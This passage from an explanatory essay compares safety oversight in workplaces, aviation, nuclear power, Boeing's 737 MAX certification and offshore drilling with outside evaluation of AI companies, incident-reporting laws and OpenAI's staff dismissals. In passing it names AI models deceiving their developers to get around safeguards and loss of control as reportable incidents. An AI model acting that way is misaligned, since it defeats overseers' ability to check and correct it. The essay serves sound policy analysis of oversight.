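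Johnson and colleagues also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using statistical predictions to choose which workplaces to inspect. Choosing the workplaces expected to have the most injuries would have worked nearly as well. Injury records that are too noisy for comparing two roofing firms can still help an agency decide where to send inspectors, because its choices only have to be right on average.

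Publicity can extend the effect of an inspection to other firms. In 2009 the workplace-safety regulator OSHA began issuing press releases about fines above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from that of the violations, since firms fined just above it are probably much like those fined just below. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

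*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that after a press release about one workplace's safety violations, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. Workplaces in areas with weak unions didn't improve. Bad publicity probably works partly by helping workers bargain for safer conditions, so it may do little where they can't bargain.

OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had found. Publicising problems that staff or companies report voluntarily could have the opposite effect, because they could avoid embarrassment by not reporting them. Aviation deals with this by keeping secret the names of people who report mistakes.

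### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to land allowed. *Secret is safe*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports that United Airlines had a similar incident that October and told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its crews found such clearances confusing. The FAA reportedly didn't know what to do with the information.

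The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. Pilots were being asked to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Their union proposed that NASA collect the reports instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it works:

1. Somebody who makes a mistake or sees a danger sends NASA a report. If it describes a violation, the person must usually send it within ten days to qualify for protection.
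2. At least two analysts, many of them experienced pilots or controllers, read the report within five working days. They may phone the person for more details.
3. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA.
4. NASA returns the part of the form with the person's name on it as proof of reporting, removes identifying details from its own files and destroys the original report.
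5. Some reports go into a public database without names.

The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional and the pilot had no other violations in the past five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Without these limits, it would also protect reckless pilots.

By the end of 2023, NASA had sent 7,436 alerts. AOPA credits the system with helping bring about the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight. In another case, pilots reported that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were dazzling them, and the plant eventually repositioned the mirrors.

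No experiment has tested how the system affects accidents, and its reports can't be used to calculate an accident rate. NASA received about 90,000 reports in 2014 and 106,000 in 2023, but the increase could reflect more danger or more willingness to report. People also describe their own mistakes as favourably as they can. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports by European commercial pilots and found benefits from confidential reporting, but few chances to learn from incidents caused by pilots' poor decisions.

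NASA also can't make anyone fix a problem. As Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process*, voluntary reporting depends on people believing that somebody will respond. The FAA had data on dozens of close calls near Reagan National Airport before the 2025 collision there, but didn't use the data to prevent it.

### Independent accident investigation

After a US air crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, since 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. An investigation has four main steps:

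1. Investigators take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders.
2. The airline, the manufacturer and unions lend technical experts, but the NTSB leads the work and excludes their lawyers and insurers.
3. The board decides on the probable cause and publishes its report with much of the evidence. Nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over its wording.
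4. The board recommends changes. The Department of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days, but it may refuse them.

The NTSB says that more than 80% of its recommendations lead to action. A revised manual and an expensive new safety system count equally toward that figure. After a 1969 crash in Connecticut, the board first called for automatic controls to prevent train collisions. Congress required them in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing them in 2020.

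Outside investigations probably help despite such delays, since US freight railroads seem to have learned from each other's accidents mainly through them. They also keep the record truthful, because a company can't choose which parts of its accident the public reads about.

### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. US nuclear companies feared that another accident at any one plant could close all of them, so that year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other:

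1. About every two years, a team of around 20 people, including staff from other companies' plants, spends roughly two weeks watching a plant's staff at work.
2. INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and sends a confidential report to the company's chief executive.
3. At an annual meeting, the industry's chief executives learn how each other's plants did.
4. The companies' shared insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

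A plant manager can more easily dismiss a government inspector than a respected manager from another plant. But peer pressure alone didn't always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to make the necessary changes. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and senior executives left.

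Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and companies improved their equipment, so we can't separate the effects. Inspectors can miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the reactor's lid that both INPO and the NRC had missed. Acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water.

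INPO keeps its grades confidential, which may make companies more willing to cooperate. Its oversight makes plants safer but adds little to the public record, and people living near a plant can't use the grades to judge its operator.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. It delegated this way for decades while flying became much safer, but the arrangement failed with Boeing's 737 MAX.

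Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the planes crashed after faulty readings from a single sensor on each repeatedly triggered the software, killing 346 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

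During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the plane's tail control from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA staff didn't learn of the change. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

The Boeing employees who worked for the FAA were in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors. The company they were checking paid them and could affect their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported perceiving undue pressure. The FAA also kept too little expertise on the software to notice what Boeing had left out.

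Better information alone would not have been enough. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened about three months after the analysis. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

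### What changed after Deepwater Horizon

Eight major reports on the Deepwater Horizon disaster and offshore safety made more than 150 recommendations. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) checked what had happened to the main ones.

| Advice | What happened by 2023 |
|---|---|
| Separate safety from collecting revenue | The government created a safety agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement |
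| Make companies run safety management systems | The government required them, with outside audits, but companies applied them unevenly |
| Collect data on near misses | Companies producing 92% of US offshore oil and gas joined a voluntary scheme, but most smaller companies did not |
| Protect workers who report dangers | Congress did not strengthen the law |
| Make companies prove in advance that they can control major hazards | The government did not adopt this as a general rule |
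| Set up an industry safety body like INPO | The industry created one, but membership is optional and it doesn't bring chief executives together to press each other |

The government was more willing to reorganise its own agency and require new paperwork than to change who has power over whom. For example, contractors do about 80% of offshore work, but the new agency can require safety management systems only from the companies that hire them. The agency also weakened some of its own reforms. In 2018 it dropped a 2016 requirement for outside experts to verify that certain equipment could withstand the most extreme conditions.

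Workers probably report more incidents when the law protects them from punishment. The near-miss scheme copies aviation's reporting system and can keep a worker's name secret, but it doesn't protect workers from punishment if they contributed to the incident. Workers seldom report to it directly, while the aviation system receives about 100,000 reports a year. Aviation also has far more staff and a much longer history, so legal protection is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

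Requiring companies to justify their plans in advance may be feasible in the United States, where regulators have used a similar process for deepwater oil and gas production since 1995. Engineers must justify the plans before work starts. By 2013, the process had covered 410 projects, with one death and no significant spill. By the rule of three, the risk of a significant spill is below about 0.7% per project, with 95% confidence.

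The National Academies judged that the reforms since 2010 had reduced the industry's risk overall. They also warned that the accident data weren't good enough to show a trend, so their judgment is mostly about safeguards.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies began giving some outside evaluators much greater access in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would treat a team from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, much like its own employees. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

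Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs. METR may then say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what Anthropic had reported in August about AI speeding up its own research. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

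*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that August report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version also gave a central estimate just under two, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was technically consistent with that estimate, but readers would have thought the company was further below two than it was. They would probably never have learned this without outside access.

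Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. That may be a good reason, since details of how to speed up AI research could accelerate the race between developers. But the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgment and honesty.

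*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't provide a real check on the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges argues that METR also has too few staff, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Banks, by contrast, can't dismiss their examiners.

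The objection about power is stronger than the one about friendships, because an evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to be careful about what it writes, even if nobody threatens it. This applies to METR too, although it did publish a finding that Anthropic might not have wanted. METR should also depend less on any one company than Gujarat's auditors did, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

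OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each has an agreed area to examine. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. One evaluator may notice what another missed, but only where their areas overlap.

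### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn from a company's staff, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how that can go wrong. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

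The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

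Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other staff may now be less willing to volunteer information. AI researchers may have to guess whether telling an evaluator something counts as leaking, whereas pilots who report mistakes know in advance what the rules protect.

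### Incident-reporting laws

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a state-appointed group of experts, recommended outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful incidents. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, includes the last two. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an immediate risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

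The definition of a critical incident leaves out many near misses. Loss of control of a model and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards can count only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. Similar rules in aviation would not have covered the confusion that United reported before the 1974 crash.

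The law bars developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with the problem. It doesn't mention outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who takes a concern directly to one may have less protection.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying code, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. A New York law that takes effect in 2027 sets a 72-hour deadline. These duties improve the record only if companies look for incidents, and no law required the search in which Anthropic found its three break-ins.

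### How AI oversight compares

| Feature | Where it seems to have helped | AI companies at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else chooses and pays the auditor | Gujarat's factories | Companies choose their evaluators |
| A second team checks the auditor's findings | Gujarat's factories | No regular checks, and companies withhold some of the evidence |
| Clear protection for people who report mistakes | Aviation | Some legal protection, but none specifically for talking to evaluators |
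| Investigators who publish what they find | Aviation and railways | Evaluators can publish, but companies can remove information |
| A regulator that can stop the work | Nuclear plants | Evaluators can't, and the California and New York laws mainly provide for fines |

Outside evaluators see far more of AI companies' work than most outsiders saw of Boeing's certification work, and one evaluator, METR, has already made one company's public record more accurate. But the companies still decide who gets access, even though several of them signed a White House accord in 2026 promising to work with outside evaluators.

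The Gujarat experiment suggests an alternative in which companies pay into a common fund and a public body assigns their evaluators, has a second team repeat some of the tests, and decides what has to stay secret. Letting the second team examine evidence inside the company would make confidentiality less of a problem. The main obstacle is a shortage of evaluators. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms for a few hundred factories, but METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other organisations could replace it.
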